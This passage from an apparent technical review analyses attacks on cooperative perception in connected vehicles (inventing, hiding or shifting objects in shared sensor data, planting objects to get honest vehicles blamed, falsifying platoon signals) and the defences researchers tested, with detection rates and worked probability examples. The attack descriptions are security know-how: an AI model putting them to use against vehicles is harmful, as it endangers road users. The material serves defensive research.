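| Late | Boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

With late fusion, an attacker needs no skill to invent an object but can't delete a box that an honest vehicle has sent. This protects only objects that an honest vehicle sees. If the partner at the junction is the only vehicle that can see past the van, it can hide a pedestrian by leaving her off its list.

### What the attacks achieved

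Zhang and colleagues give a total of 211 traffic scenarios in their introduction, but describe 300 simulated scenarios for adding objects and 300 for removing them. Each simulated scenario had ten frames of laser data and three to five connected vehicles, one of them controlled by the attacker. The target was within 30 metres of the victim. Adding an object counted as a success if any detected box overlapped the chosen spot, and removing one counted as a success if none did. This standard is generous for added objects, though the detected boxes overlapped the intended ones by about half on average.

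The attacker in this study has full control of one legitimate vehicle and can change anything that vehicle sends. The attacker also has a copy of the perception model, because every participant runs one, and knows where the other vehicles are and what they sent in earlier frames. The attacker can't break the encryption and doesn't control every vehicle nearby. Under early fusion, the attacker didn't need access to the model to add an object.

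For the tests with real vehicles, the researchers drove three Lincoln sedans with laser scanners and radios around Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town. They recorded eight situations of five seconds each and applied the attacks to the recordings, so nobody was at risk. Depending on the type of fusion, the attacks added a fake object in 87% or 92% of frames and removed a real one in 79% or 95%. In one case, an attack made Baidu's Apollo driving software stop for a nonexistent vehicle while the victim was turning right on a green light. In another, the victim was pulling out of a parking place while a vehicle approached from behind. The attack hid that vehicle for the first 45 of the 50 frames, and it reappeared too late for Apollo to avoid a simulated collision.

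### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that relies on the fact that a place can't be empty and occupied at the same time. Each vehicle first discards the laser points that lie off the road or on the ground, then groups the rest into clusters, each of which should be one object.

The vehicle then draws a flat map and marks the outline of each cluster as occupied. It marks an area as free if the laser reached the ground there without hitting anything above it. It marks everything else as unknown, including whatever lies behind an object or more than 50 metres away. The vehicle broadcasts this map along with the speed and direction of each object. A map takes about 10 kilobytes, so sending ten a second would need about 0.8 megabits per second, roughly nine times what Qu and colleagues needed to send detections.

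The maps come from slightly different moments, so the receiver moves each object to its expected position at the time of the receiver's latest scan. Without this correction, an object's movement between the two scans would look like a contradiction. When the researchers added timing errors, the correction raised the detection rate for added objects from 35% to 60%, and for removed ones from 15% to 40%.

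The receiver now compares the maps with each other. If $O_i$ is the area vehicle $i$ marks as occupied and $F_j$ is the area vehicle $j$ marks as free, any sizeable overlap $O_i\cap F_j$ means that one of the two vehicles is faulty or deliberately sending false data. The receiver then raises an alert. If its own sensors cover the disputed area, it uses their readings; otherwise, it treats the area as unknown.

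Finally, it merges the maps into a single occupied area $O$ and a single free area $F$, and compares them with the area $Y$ inside the boxes that its detector found in the shared data:

$$\text{suspected additions}=Y\cap F,\qquad \text{suspected removals}=O\setminus Y$$

A box on free ground suggests that somebody added an object, and an occupied area without a box suggests that somebody removed one. The receiver ignores mismatches below a minimum area because ordinary measurement errors cause small ones.

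The whole process took 92 milliseconds on a computer in a vehicle. It runs alongside normal perception, so the car can get the warning before the next scan finishes.

### Why an honest vehicle must see the same place

Suppose the partner invents a pedestrian behind the van, while another, honest vehicle can see that the crossing is empty. If the partner marks the spot as occupied, its map contradicts the honest vehicle's map. If it marks the spot as free or unknown to avoid the contradiction, the merged map shows free ground under the pedestrian's box. The car gets an alert either way, but it still has to work out which vehicle is at fault.

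The car's own map marks the area behind the van as unknown. Without the honest vehicle, the only other map comes from the attacker, who can make it fit the invented pedestrian, so comparing the maps reveals no conflict.

In the simulations, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9% within 10 metres, but the victim could see much of that area too. It detected 80 to 85% of false boxes using everyone's maps, and would have detected 70 to 78% using only its own. These averages therefore give little evidence of how well detection works where the victim's view is blocked, because its own map is blank there and detection depends entirely on the other vehicles' maps.

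### What the detection rates count

Zhang and colleagues report in their summary that the defence detects 91.5% of attacks with 3% false positives. In their detailed simulation results, the defence raised an alarm at the right spot in only 81 to 84% of attack scenarios, depending on the attack, and the false-positive rate ranged from 2.0% to 5.6%. Their appendix on reproducing the work refers to the detailed results, so these are safer to use. On the Mcity recordings, the detection rate was 85.3% and the false-positive rate was 2.6%.

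The results are worse for pedestrians, who take up so little space that a small measurement error can look like a contradiction. The detection rate for added pedestrians was 78.4%, close to the rate for vehicles, but the false-positive rate rose to 14.5%. For removed pedestrians, the detection rate was 38.2% and the false-positive rate was 13.9%.

A false-positive rate of 3% sounds low, but what it would mean for a driver depends on what it is a percentage of. A scanner running at 10 frames a second produces 600 frames a minute:

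| If 3% is the share of | Number per minute | False alarms per minute |
|---|---|---|
| One-second clips | 60 | 1.8 |
| Frames | 600 | 18 |
| Detected objects, at ten per frame | 6,000 | 180 |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the rate over whole laser images and included ordinary detection mistakes as well as attacks, but they don't state the denominator. Most of the false alarms were for real objects with badly placed boxes. This suggests that they counted objects, which would give the highest number in the table and mean that the system is far from ready to control the brakes.

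A car could cut its false alarms by more than 80% by ignoring those about 60 metres or more from any honest vehicle. It could also wait for three alarms in a row before reacting. At a false alarm rate of 3% per frame, three in a row would happen by chance only about once an hour if errors in successive frames were independent, but they aren't, because a badly placed box often stays badly placed. Waiting would also miss some attacks. If each frame had an independent 83% chance of exposing an attack, all three frames would expose it only 57% of the time.

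Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains an attack, and the detector catches 91.5% of attacks but also raises an alarm in 3% of honest frames. An alarm's likelihood ratio is then 30.5, which raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to only 0.3%. If the car braked hard at every alarm, false alarms would cause far more needless braking than attacks would.

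How early the alarm comes also matters. In the Mcity tests, alarms came about 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking would have happened. The car approaching the junction would cover 22.5 metres in that time, enough to stop by braking hard but not gently.

### Small shifts that add up

In 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Mao studied an attack that this comparison mostly misses. The attacker makes a real vehicle appear up to half a metre from where it is, over three frames, without inventing or hiding anything.

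The false box still covers most of the area that honest vehicles mark as occupied. For example, if a car 4.5 metres long is reported 0.3 metres to one side of its true position, its box extends over at most 1.35 square metres of free ground. In these tests, the map comparison raised an alarm only when such an area exceeded 1.7 square metres. A lower limit would catch smaller shifts but would also raise more false alarms, since maps from honest vehicles never match perfectly.

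The error grows inside the victim's own software, where a tracker estimates an object's speed from its recent positions and a predictor extends that movement into the future. If a car in the next lane seems to come half a metre closer in 0.3 seconds, the tracker may estimate that it is moving sideways at 1.7 metres per second. At that speed it would cover 3.3 metres in the next two seconds, almost the width of a lane. In the experiments, shifts of half a metre per frame led to a tracking error of about 1.4 metres and a prediction error of 3 to 5 metres.

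The researchers first tested this on recorded traffic, where the victim couldn't react. They called a case dangerous if the predicted path of the other vehicle came within 3 metres of the victim. With full access to the victim's prediction software, the attacker created dangerous cases in 25 to 46% of simulated recordings. When the victim used prediction software the attacker had not prepared for, 38 to 50% of cases were dangerous, so keeping the software secret would not have protected the victim. On recordings from real vehicles, only 7 to 11% of cases were dangerous.

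They then let a simulated car respond to what it perceived. On 9 of 12 clear roads, the car braked for a lane change that wasn't happening. The attack cut its speed by about half within a second, an average drop of 11.7 km/h. In another ten runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, and the attacker made that vehicle appear to be out of the way. The car braked late in four of these runs, and some runs ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h.

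The samples are small, so with 9 successes in 12 trials (75%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The 75% also does not measure the risk on an ordinary journey, because the attack needs a suitable vehicle close to the victim, and the attacker searched for roads where it would work. On some of those roads, the attack did not cause braking when the researchers repeated it. Only the victim and the attacker were connected, so no honest vehicle could contradict the false data. Several attempts failed because the tracker smoothed out the shift or the planner had left enough room.

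### Checking one object at a time

Two of the other defences that Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested missed nearly all of these attacks because they compare whole feature maps. A shifted vehicle affects about 400 of a map's 140,000 cells, so averaging over the whole map hides the difference. The researchers' own defence checks only the cells around one object.

It first selects objects whose predicted paths come close to the car's planned path, or would if the object were about half a metre from where it seems to be. Like the rule in the previous section, this limits checks to reports that could change the decision. The car then compares each object's position from the shared data with the position from its own sensors. If the two agree, it accepts the object. Otherwise, it compares the vehicles' features in the small area around the object and raises an alarm if they differ more than they do in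 95% of honest cases.

The limits for all the defences allowed 5% false positives, so a detector that guessed at random would catch 5% of attacks:

| What the defence compares | Simulated, shifts of 0.5 to 2 m | Simulated, at most 0.5 m per frame | Real recordings, 0.5 to 2 m | Real recordings, at most 0.5 m per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and occupied space | 47–73% | 5–13% | 22% | about 6% |
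| Whole feature maps | 7–10% | 5–9% | 7% | 4–6% |
| Features around one object | 96–99% | 58–84% | 81% | 49–53% |

Comparing free and occupied space worked poorly on the real recordings, even when the shifts were larger. The maps had to be estimated from noisy data, and they differed a good deal even when nobody was attacking. The object-level check also gets weaker as the shift shrinks, because each cell of the feature map is 0.4 metres wide and a shift of less than half a cell changes very little.

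An attacker can also make the attack harder to detect by accepting a lower success rate. In the simulations with larger shifts, the object-level check caught only 9 to 15% of attacks that used a milder version. The milder version moved the vehicle to roughly the intended place in 42 to 68% of cases, compared with 75 to 94% for the full attack. Zhang, Zhang and Mao accept that their defence makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

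The 5% false alarm rate is a share of honest test cases, each about one object. If one object reached the last comparison in every frame, the car would get 30 false alarms a minute, or three if only one object a second reached it. The researchers tested the last comparison without the two earlier steps, so the rate for the complete system is unknown. The check adds less than 5 milliseconds.

These rates determine how much a car should trust a report that has passed a check. Suppose the car's trust weight for the sender is 0.9, and a dishonest sender would certainly shift the object in question. An honest report passes 95% of the time. If the check catches 80% of attacks, a dishonest report passes 20% of the time, so a pass raises the trust weight to 0.98. If the check catches only 11%, a pass raises it only to 0.91, and a car that treated the pass as proof of honesty would ignore a 9% chance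 that the sender is dishonest.

Neither defence solves the blocked-view problem. The object-level check starts from a disagreement between the shared data and the car's own sensors, but the car has no sensor data from behind the van to compare. An honest partner's features would also differ from those of vehicles that can't see the pedestrian, so a genuine warning might well look suspicious. The tests don't measure how often that would happen.

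### How far vehicles share sensor data in 2026

Most connected cars on the road don't yet share the kind of data that these attacks alter. Volkswagen's Car2X system, which is in series production, sends warnings about hazards such as a broken-down vehicle beyond a bend, according to Neacsu's *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*. *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation*, from the industry association 5GAA, reports the first road demonstration of a system much like the one at the junction, in which two vehicles shared sensor data and warned of a pedestrian crossing at a junction with a blocked view. 5GAA expects carmakers to begin mass deployment of the necessary radio technology between 2026 and 2029.

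The networks that carry this data are growing unevenly. Europe had 2.5 million equipped vehicles and about 3,000 roadside units in November 2025, according to C-Roads' *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025). In the United States, the FCC, which regulates radio spectrum, has reserved a band for vehicle communication and required a switch to a newer standard based on mobile-phone technology. China has gone furthest with roadside equipment. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) reports more than 11,000 roadside units and 20 cities with full coverage, but fewer than 30 mass-production car models that can use them. About 4% of vehicles had the technology in 2025, and the firm forecasts about 25% by 2030 if the government makes it compulsory.

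If only 4% of vehicles are equipped, these defences will usually lack the honest witness they need. If the car is already receiving data from one partner and nine other vehicles are nearby, the chance that at least one of the nine is equipped is 31%. With 25% of vehicles equipped, it would be 92%. To act as a witness, an equipped vehicle would also have to share sensor data and be able to see past the van. A roadside unit with a view of the crossing could do the same job without waiting for more drivers to buy equipped cars.

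## Finding out which vehicle sent the false data

A contradiction between two vehicles shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Suppose the partner reports a pedestrian behind the van, and another vehicle that can also see the crossing reports that it is empty. As before, the chance of a pedestrian is 5%, and a dishonest sender reports the opposite of the truth. If both sensors are perfect and the car trusts both senders equally, there is a 95% chance that the partner sent the false report, because the crossing is usually empty. If the car instead assigns a 1% chance of dishonesty to the partner and 10% to the other vehicle, the partner is still more likely to have sent the false report, with a probability of 63%.

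The car should stop whether the chance of a pedestrian is 5% or 37%, so it can act before it knows which vehicle sent the false data. But both vehicles will keep sending messages, and the car has to decide how far to rely on each. Attribution means deciding which sender is responsible for a disagreement. A trimmed mean limits the influence of false reports without attribution, but it can also discard a report from an honest sender. If the car knew which sender was responsible, it could ignore that sender and keep using the rest.

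To tell which of two vehicles sent false data, the car needs something to compare both vehicles' data with. The main methods use the car's own view, other vehicles' reports, or data about the same scene from a moment earlier, and any of these can be wrong.

### Comparing partners with the car's own view

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposed ROBOSAC, which searches for a group of partners whose data agrees with the car's own. The car first detects objects using only its own sensors and draws a bounding box around each. It then picks a few partners at random, merges their feature maps with its own and detects objects again. If the two sets of boxes are similar enough, it uses the group's result. Otherwise it tries another random group, and if it reaches the limit on tries, it relies on its own sensors.

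If a fraction $\gamma$ of the partners are attackers, a group of $s$ partners contains none of them with probability of about $(1-\gamma)^s$. To find a clean group with probability $p$, the car therefore needs this many draws, rounded up:

$$N=\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-\gamma)^s\right]}$$

With one attacker among five partners and groups of three, seven draws should succeed 99% of the time. But the formula treats each pick as independent, whereas the car picks three different partners out of only five. The true chance that a group is clean is 40%, not 51%. The experiments fit the exact calculation better than the 99% target:

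| Attackers among five partners | Group size | Draws needed for 99%, by the formula | Exact chance of success in that many draws | Frames in which the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 87% | 89% |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 94% | 97% |

On the researchers' hardware, the car's own detection took 17 milliseconds and each group took another 27, so only three groups would fit into a 100-millisecond cycle. With one attacker and groups of three, three draws found a group without the attacker in 77% of frames. The car can keep using that group if its partners stay the same.

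ROBOSAC is better at choosing which partners to use than at finding the one that sent false data. When a group fails, any of its members could be at fault. When a group of three passes, the two partners left out may still include one that sent accurate data.

*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) tests each partner separately. The car merges one partner's features with its own and scores how much the objects it had already seen have moved or become less certain. It also scores how badly a neural network trained on the changes that honest partners cause reproduces the new change. The car flags the partner if either score is among the most unusual 2.5% for honest partners, or if both are among the most unusual 5%.

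In simulated traffic, MADE caught 59% of attackers that made the smallest changes to their features and about 95% of those that made larger ones. It wrongly flagged 5.5 to 7.6% of honest partners. Attackers that work together are harder to catch because they can split the damage so that each looks acceptable alone. Average precision, a score out of 100, rises when the car detects real objects and falls when it reports false ones. Against three independent attackers, the car scored 48.5, close to the 49.6 it would get by excluding all three. Against three that coordinated their changes, it scored 44.0.

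MADE's first test penalizes a partner if its data corrupts the car's existing detections, but not if it adds new ones. A partner that reports a pedestrian hidden from the car can therefore pass this test whether the pedestrian is real or invented. More generally, ROBOSAC and MADE both judge a partner's data against the car's own view, which doesn't include the area behind the van.

### Comparing the vehicles with each other

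*From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) presents LUCIA, a defence that adjusts each vehicle's influence instead of excluding any. Many fusion networks give each vehicle's features a weight, called attention. The paper shows that an attacker can draw this attention to itself, and so hide objects, by changing its features by less than 1%. LUCIA scores each vehicle by how consistent its features are with the others' and shifts attention towards the more consistent vehicles. It succeeded against about 95% of attacks that targeted specific objects and needed less than 1/300 of the computation of an earlier defence.

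Consistency is less reliable for identifying attackers when several of them send similar false features. *GLST* (2026) reports that with two attackers, LUCIA gave honest vehicles an average trust score of 0.68 and attackers 0.62. The two groups' scores overlapped so much that any cut-off would misclassify many vehicles.

Vehicles can also disagree because one can't see what the other sees. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) allows for this by working out what each vehicle should have seen. Each vehicle uses its laser data to map the area in its view, and sends this map and its list of objects to a central computer. MATE ignores an object's absence from a vehicle's list if the object was outside that vehicle's view. If the object was in view, either it isn't real or the vehicle that didn't report it is at fault.

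MATE keeps a beta score, of the kind Jøsang and Ismail proposed, for every vehicle and every object. Suppose three vehicles with scores of 0.8 can see the crossing, but only one reports a pedestrian. The pedestrian's score starts with one mark for and one against. The report adds 0.8 for, and the two omissions add 1.6 against, so the score is 1.8/4.4, or 0.41. Leaving aside a small adjustment for uncertainty, the vehicle that reported the pedestrian then gets 0.41 of a mark for and 0.59 against, while the other two each get 0.59 for and 0.41 against. If this continues, the lone vehicle's score falls and its reports count for less.

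If the van blocks the other two vehicles' view, their failure to report the pedestrian doesn't count as evidence. The pedestrian's score rises to 1.8/2.8, or 0.64, and the lone vehicle gets more credit than blame for a claim that nobody has confirmed. Hallyburton and Pajic accept that MATE can't judge an object from a single observer, and that coordinated attackers could confirm each other's invented objects. In simulations with four observers at a junction, MATE removed 94% of the error that one attacker added to the shared list of objects, and 76% when two of the four were inventing objects.

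Giving each vehicle a single score has another weakness. If a vehicle reports nine objects correctly in every frame and lies about a tenth, and all ten count equally, its score approaches 0.9 however long MATE runs. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) addresses this with SABER, which can keep a separate score for each combination of vehicle and object. SABER starts one only when a vehicle keeps disagreeing with the others about an object near one of them. It bases that score only on the others' reports, so no vehicle can confirm its own claim. A vehicle's overall trust can't exceed its lowest score. In the comparison that favoured it most, SABER detected 96.4 percentage points more attacks with invented objects than ROBOSAC, which must have detected fewer than 4%. But SABER isn't designed to catch a vehicle that hides a pedestrian by claiming it couldn't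 see the crossing.

### Two groups and the previous frame

An attacker may also have interfered with the car's own laser scanner. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid relying on any vehicle, including the car itself. Their method, pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), compares each new picture of the scene with the last one that seemed clean.

PRBI measures the similarity of two frames as the number of matching boxes divided by the number of distinct boxes across both. If each frame has ten boxes and eight match, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. In the researchers' tests, consecutive frames had a similarity of about 0.8 without an attack and rarely more than 0.3 with one, so they set the threshold at 0.35.

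When the merged picture's similarity falls below this threshold, the car splits all the vehicles, including itself, into two groups. It detects objects from each group's data and compares each result with the last clean frame. Every vehicle in a group gets a pass if the group's similarity is above the threshold, and none does otherwise.

The share of checks passed, $\eta$, gives an estimate of the number of attackers, $k$. A group normally passes only if it contains no attackers. In a random split, each attacker has an even chance of being in the other group, so a group is clean with probability of about $(1/2)^k$. Setting this equal to $\eta$ gives

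$$k\approx\log_2\frac{1}{\eta}$$

If a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two attackers, and if an eighth pass, three.

PRBI splits the vehicles by suspicion rather than at random. It puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group, taking as many as its current estimate of the number of attackers, rounded down, and puts the rest in the other. Suppose two vehicles out of five are attackers and the estimate is 1.9. PRBI isolates one attacker, but the other is still in the larger group, so both groups fail. This lowers $\eta$ and raises the estimate. Once the estimate reaches 2, PRBI isolates both attackers and the three honest vehicles pass, which raises $\eta$ and lowers the estimate. The estimate therefore settles around 2.

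This feedback matters more than the argument about random splits. If the splits were random, the three honest vehicles would pass about a quarter of the time and the attackers would never pass. Then $\eta$ would be about 0.15, and the formula would give 2.7 attackers.

Once the estimated number of attackers is stable and equals the number of vehicles that have never passed, PRBI identifies those vehicles as the attackers. Until then, the car uses data only from vehicles that have passed at least once. With five vehicles, identification took between two and just over four frames on average, depending on the number of attackers. PRBI found every attacker, but when there were two, it also misidentified 6% of the honest vehicles as attackers because it stopped too soon.

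On average, PRBI needed 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC when ROBOSAC had to find all the honest partners. The frame in which an attack begins can take up to eight checks, because both groups may contain attackers and the car must keep splitting them until it finds a clean set. When the number of attackers grew in proportion to the number of vehicles, PRBI needed about 100 frames for 15 vehicles and up to 500 for 20, or about 10 and 50 seconds at ten frames a second.

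With the main fusion network, PRBI recovered 79.4 to 86.9% of the average precision lost to the attacks, which brought precision back to about 83 to 88% of its level before the attack. The paper's summary describes the first range as shares of the precision before the attack, but its detailed results show that they are shares of the loss. For example, one attack cut the score from 80.7 to 17.0, and PRBI raised it to 68.9. A car using only its own sensors would have scored 56.4.

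PRBI has to assume that the first frame is correct. If an attacker has been lying from the start, its false data becomes the reference, and honest groups may fail the checks because they contradict it. PRBI also assumes that all the attackers attack at the same time. It still found them when they attacked only every third or fifth frame, because it runs its checks only when something looks wrong. If they took turns, the inactive ones could pass the checks.

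The threshold is a bigger problem at the junction. Hiding one object out of ten leaves a similarity of 0.9 if nothing else changes, which is too high to trigger the search for attackers. Yu and colleagues argue that an attack that barely changes what is detected won't cause irreversible harm, but that is hard to accept if the missing object is a pedestrian.

### When an honest vehicle looks dishonest

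Methods that do react to a single object can blame the wrong vehicle. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the researchers who built SABER, showed this with physical objects that laser scanners detect from some directions but not from others. An attacker places such an object where one honest vehicle will miss it and others will see it. Every vehicle reports truthfully, but the one that missed the object appears to be hiding it. The attacker needs no access to any vehicle or to the network.

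The defence gives some contradictions too much weight. Suppose 1% of vehicles are dishonest, and a dishonest vehicle contradicts the others about a given object 80% of the time. If honest vehicles do so only 1% of the time, one contradiction raises the probability of dishonesty from 1% to 45%. But if the object's shape makes honest vehicles in that position contradict the others 80% of the time too, the contradiction is no evidence of dishonesty, and the probability should stay at 1%. The defence has no way to distinguish such objects from others.

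The table shows how often each defence penalized the chosen honest vehicle in simulated traffic, using the combination of object and detector that worked best against it. The last column shows the effect of a remedy that leaves disputed regions out of the trust scores:

| Defence | No attack | With the planted object | With the object and the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 13% | 88% | 29% |
| Comparison of free and occupied space | – | 51% | 0.5% |
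| MADE | 10% | 52% | 9% |
| LUCIA | 37% | 57% | 10% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because MATE's figures are shares of ten-frame scenarios and the others are shares of frames. The attack explains only part of LUCIA's 57%, since LUCIA also gave the same honest vehicle very little weight in 37% of frames without an attack. On recordings from real vehicles, where sensors are noisier, MATE penalized the honest vehicle in 28% of scenarios without an attack and in 55% with one.

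The attacks lowered average precision by up to 6 points, or up to 13 in scenarios chosen to suit the attacker. But an average over the whole scene can hide the most serious loss. If the wrongly blamed vehicle is the only one that can see past the van, the car loses its view of the crossing.

### Sensitivity against fair blame

Liu and colleagues describe a dilemma between sensitivity and attribution. A defence that reacts strongly to one disputed object can catch a vehicle that lies about one pedestrian, but an attacker can exploit that reaction to get an honest vehicle blamed. In their tests, ROBOSAC rarely penalized the honest vehicle because it compares whole scenes, and one object makes little difference. For the same reason, it misses most lies about one object. Averaging features over larger areas in LUCIA reduced false blame but also blurred the evidence LUCIA needs to detect an attack.

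A defence can also detect one kind of disagreement but miss another. MATE reacts to missing objects, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that both it and ROBOSAC caught at most 5% of attacks that slightly shifted a vehicle's position. SABER would probably be vulnerable to planted objects as well, because a vehicle's lowest score limits its overall trust, and one persistent disagreement is enough to lower that score.

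TrustReflect, the remedy in the table, relies on the honest vehicle's ability, in many cases, to tell from its own data that something is odd. Each vehicle applies the defence to its own perception before sending it. If a region looks suspicious, the vehicle marks it as uncertain, and receivers leave that region out when they calculate trust. This adds one field to each message and requires no retraining. It reduced the tested attacks' success rates by 35 to 100%.

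A liar can't use the mark to get an invented pedestrian accepted, because receivers also leave the marked region out of the merged picture. But a compromised partner could withhold a warning about a real pedestrian by marking the crossing as uncertain, and it would lose no trust. The car would then decide as if it had received no report, so at the quiet crossing it would drive on.

The car could also discount a partner's report only for the object in dispute, act cautiously around that object, and continue to use the partner's other reports. It could exclude a partner only after disagreements about several objects in different places, which an attacker with one planted object would find hard to arrange. An attacker that lies only once would avoid exclusion, but the car would still discount the false report if another vehicle could contradict it.

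### Certificates, misbehaviour reports and revocation

A certificate doesn't guarantee that a message is true, but it helps identify the sender, because a valid signature ties a false message to a particular certificate. However, vehicles change certificates to avoid being tracked. When a partner switches to a new one, the car may lose the trust score it had built up for that partner, and only an authority that can link the certificates can exclude the partner permanently.

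An authority can also judge blame more fairly than one car can, because it can compare reports from many places. An honest vehicle that passes a planted object may attract several complaints at one spot, whereas a vehicle that fabricates data will probably attract complaints elsewhere too. For this comparison, the authority needs the conflicting data from both sides, not just the name of the vehicle that the car's defence picked out.

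The whole process takes too long to help with the current manoeuvre. At 40 metres from the crossing, the car has about 1.4 seconds before it must brake hard. PRBI could finish in that time, since with five vehicles it could take under half a second at ten frames a second, but revocation takes longer. The authority must wait until the car can send its evidence, then examine it and revoke the sender's credentials. Other vehicles are protected only after they learn of the revocation or the sender's remaining certificates expire. Revocation can therefore protect the car at this junction only if earlier victims reported the same sender long enough ago.

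## Acting before a report is confirmed

The car at the junction must choose a speed long before anyone can check whether its partner's report is true. It can protect itself by choosing an action whose outcome would be acceptable even if the report were false. The car should therefore become more cautious fairly readily in response to a report, but require stronger evidence before becoming less cautious. It should also keep a fallback that needs only its own sensors.

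### Adding and removing caution

Suppose the van hides the crossing until the car is 10 metres away, and the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, the car needs almost 22 metres to stop, so it has to rely on its partner. At 9.8 metres per second (35 km/h), it needs only 10 metres. If the car slows to that speed in time, it can stop for anybody it sees on the crossing, whatever the partner reported.

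The table gives the car's expected loss under different rules. As before, a needless stop has a loss of 1, a collision has a loss of 100, and an honest partner detects 95% of pedestrians and raises false alarms 2% of the time. A needless slowdown to 35 km/h has a loss of 0.2.

| Chance of a pedestrian | Car's rule | Honest partner | Partner that reports the opposite of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
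| 5% | Stop whatever the report | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5% | Drive on after "clear" | 0.27 | 5.95 |
| 0.1% | Drive on whatever the report | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | Stop after "pedestrian" | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| 0.1% | Slow down after "pedestrian" | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Relying on a liar's "clear" adds 5.0 to the expected loss, while relying on a liar's warning adds only 1.0, which is the reason to treat the two reports differently. This rule limits the worst outcome but doesn't always lower the average loss. An honest partner reduces the car's expected loss by 0.68 at the busier crossing and by less than 0.08 at the quiet one, where there is rarely anybody to hit. Driving on after "clear" at the busier crossing therefore lowers the average loss if fewer than 12% of partners lie, while stopping after a warning at the quiet crossing lowers it only if fewer than 7% do. Slowing down instead of stopping raises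 the second limit to 31%, so the car can act on many more warnings if its first response is mild.

Even a mildly cautious response to unconfirmed reports gives an attacker some influence over traffic. The attacker can make a car brake by misreporting a real vehicle's position, or block a junction by inventing vehicles. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* that both fake vehicles and uncooperative real ones can cause traffic jams as well as collisions. In a simulation in *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Trust-Aware Robust Event-Triggered Control* (2024), the attacker placed six fake vehicles in three of eight lanes. A car that gave way to every reported vehicle could wait indefinitely for the fake ones. The proposed controller uses each vehicle's trust score to balance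 safety against traffic flow, and keeps coordination safe even if it wrongly flags an honest vehicle.

### Following closely on a transmitted signal

A platoon is a line of vehicles that save motorway space by following each other closely. They can leave smaller gaps because they rely on reports from their partners. With ordinary adaptive cruise control, a car measures the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead with radar or a similar sensor. With cooperative adaptive cruise control, it also receives the acceleration that the vehicle ahead transmits, and in some designs the leader's too. This signal can arrive as the brakes come on, whereas radar can detect braking only after the vehicle ahead has begun to slow.

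Suppose the follower copies the braking of the car ahead after a delay of $\tau$. If the car ahead slows from speed $v_0$ to $v_1$, the follower stays at the higher speed for $\tau$ longer, so the gap shrinks by

$$\tau\,(v_0-v_1)$$

At 30 metres per second, a car that takes 0.6 seconds to react using radar needs an 18-metre gap to avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes to a full stop. If the transmitted signal cuts the delay to 0.2 seconds, a 6-metre gap is enough, so each car can follow 12 metres closer.

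If the signal is false, the follower lacks those 12 metres. With a 6-metre gap and only its radar, it can avoid a collision as long as the car ahead slows by no more than 10 metres per second. If that car brakes at 8 metres per second squared until it stops, the follower hits it about 1.6 seconds after the braking starts, at a relative speed of 4.8 metres per second (17 km/h). These figures assume that the signal only fails to report the braking. If it falsely reported acceleration, the follower would speed up first.

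Some cooperative systems leave a larger gap. In the simulations in *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), the shortest gap without noticeable speed fluctuations was 0.5 seconds, or 15 metres at this speed. With that gap, the follower in the example, using radar alone, would avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead slowed by 25 metres per second, but not if it stopped completely.

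Very short gaps also require more data from the partner. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026), the vehicle ahead transmits its intended acceleration, its actual acceleration and its speed. The overlap among these signals corrects for errors in the follower's model of the vehicle ahead, but it offers little protection against a dishonest sender, which can falsify all three consistently.

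### False data in three controllers

Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017), in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, simulated a platoon of eight vehicles whose leader repeatedly sped up and slowed down. The attacker controlled one of the followers. It either jammed all messages or sent a false position, speed or acceleration. The table shows which attacks caused crashes with each of three controllers:

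| Controller | False position | False speed | False acceleration | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance, using speed and acceleration from the leader and the vehicle ahead | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speed-dependent gap, estimating the acceleration ahead if messages stop | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus, using position, speed and acceleration from every vehicle | Yes | No | No | Yes |

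Only the consensus controller used transmitted positions directly, and a false position could cause a crash only with that controller. It tolerated false accelerations, probably because each vehicle took all the others into account, but it also kept larger gaps.

These simulations were meant to find the greatest possible damage, and some of the false values were unrealistic. One attacker reported braking at 30 metres per second squared, about three times what an ordinary car can manage. Van der Heijden and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility checks could catch most of these attacks fairly easily. An attacker that reported false but physically possible values would be harder to catch. The researchers also warn that returning to ordinary cruise control may not prevent a crash, since a car that stops using its partner's reports is still only a few metres behind it.

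### A limit on what the signal can do

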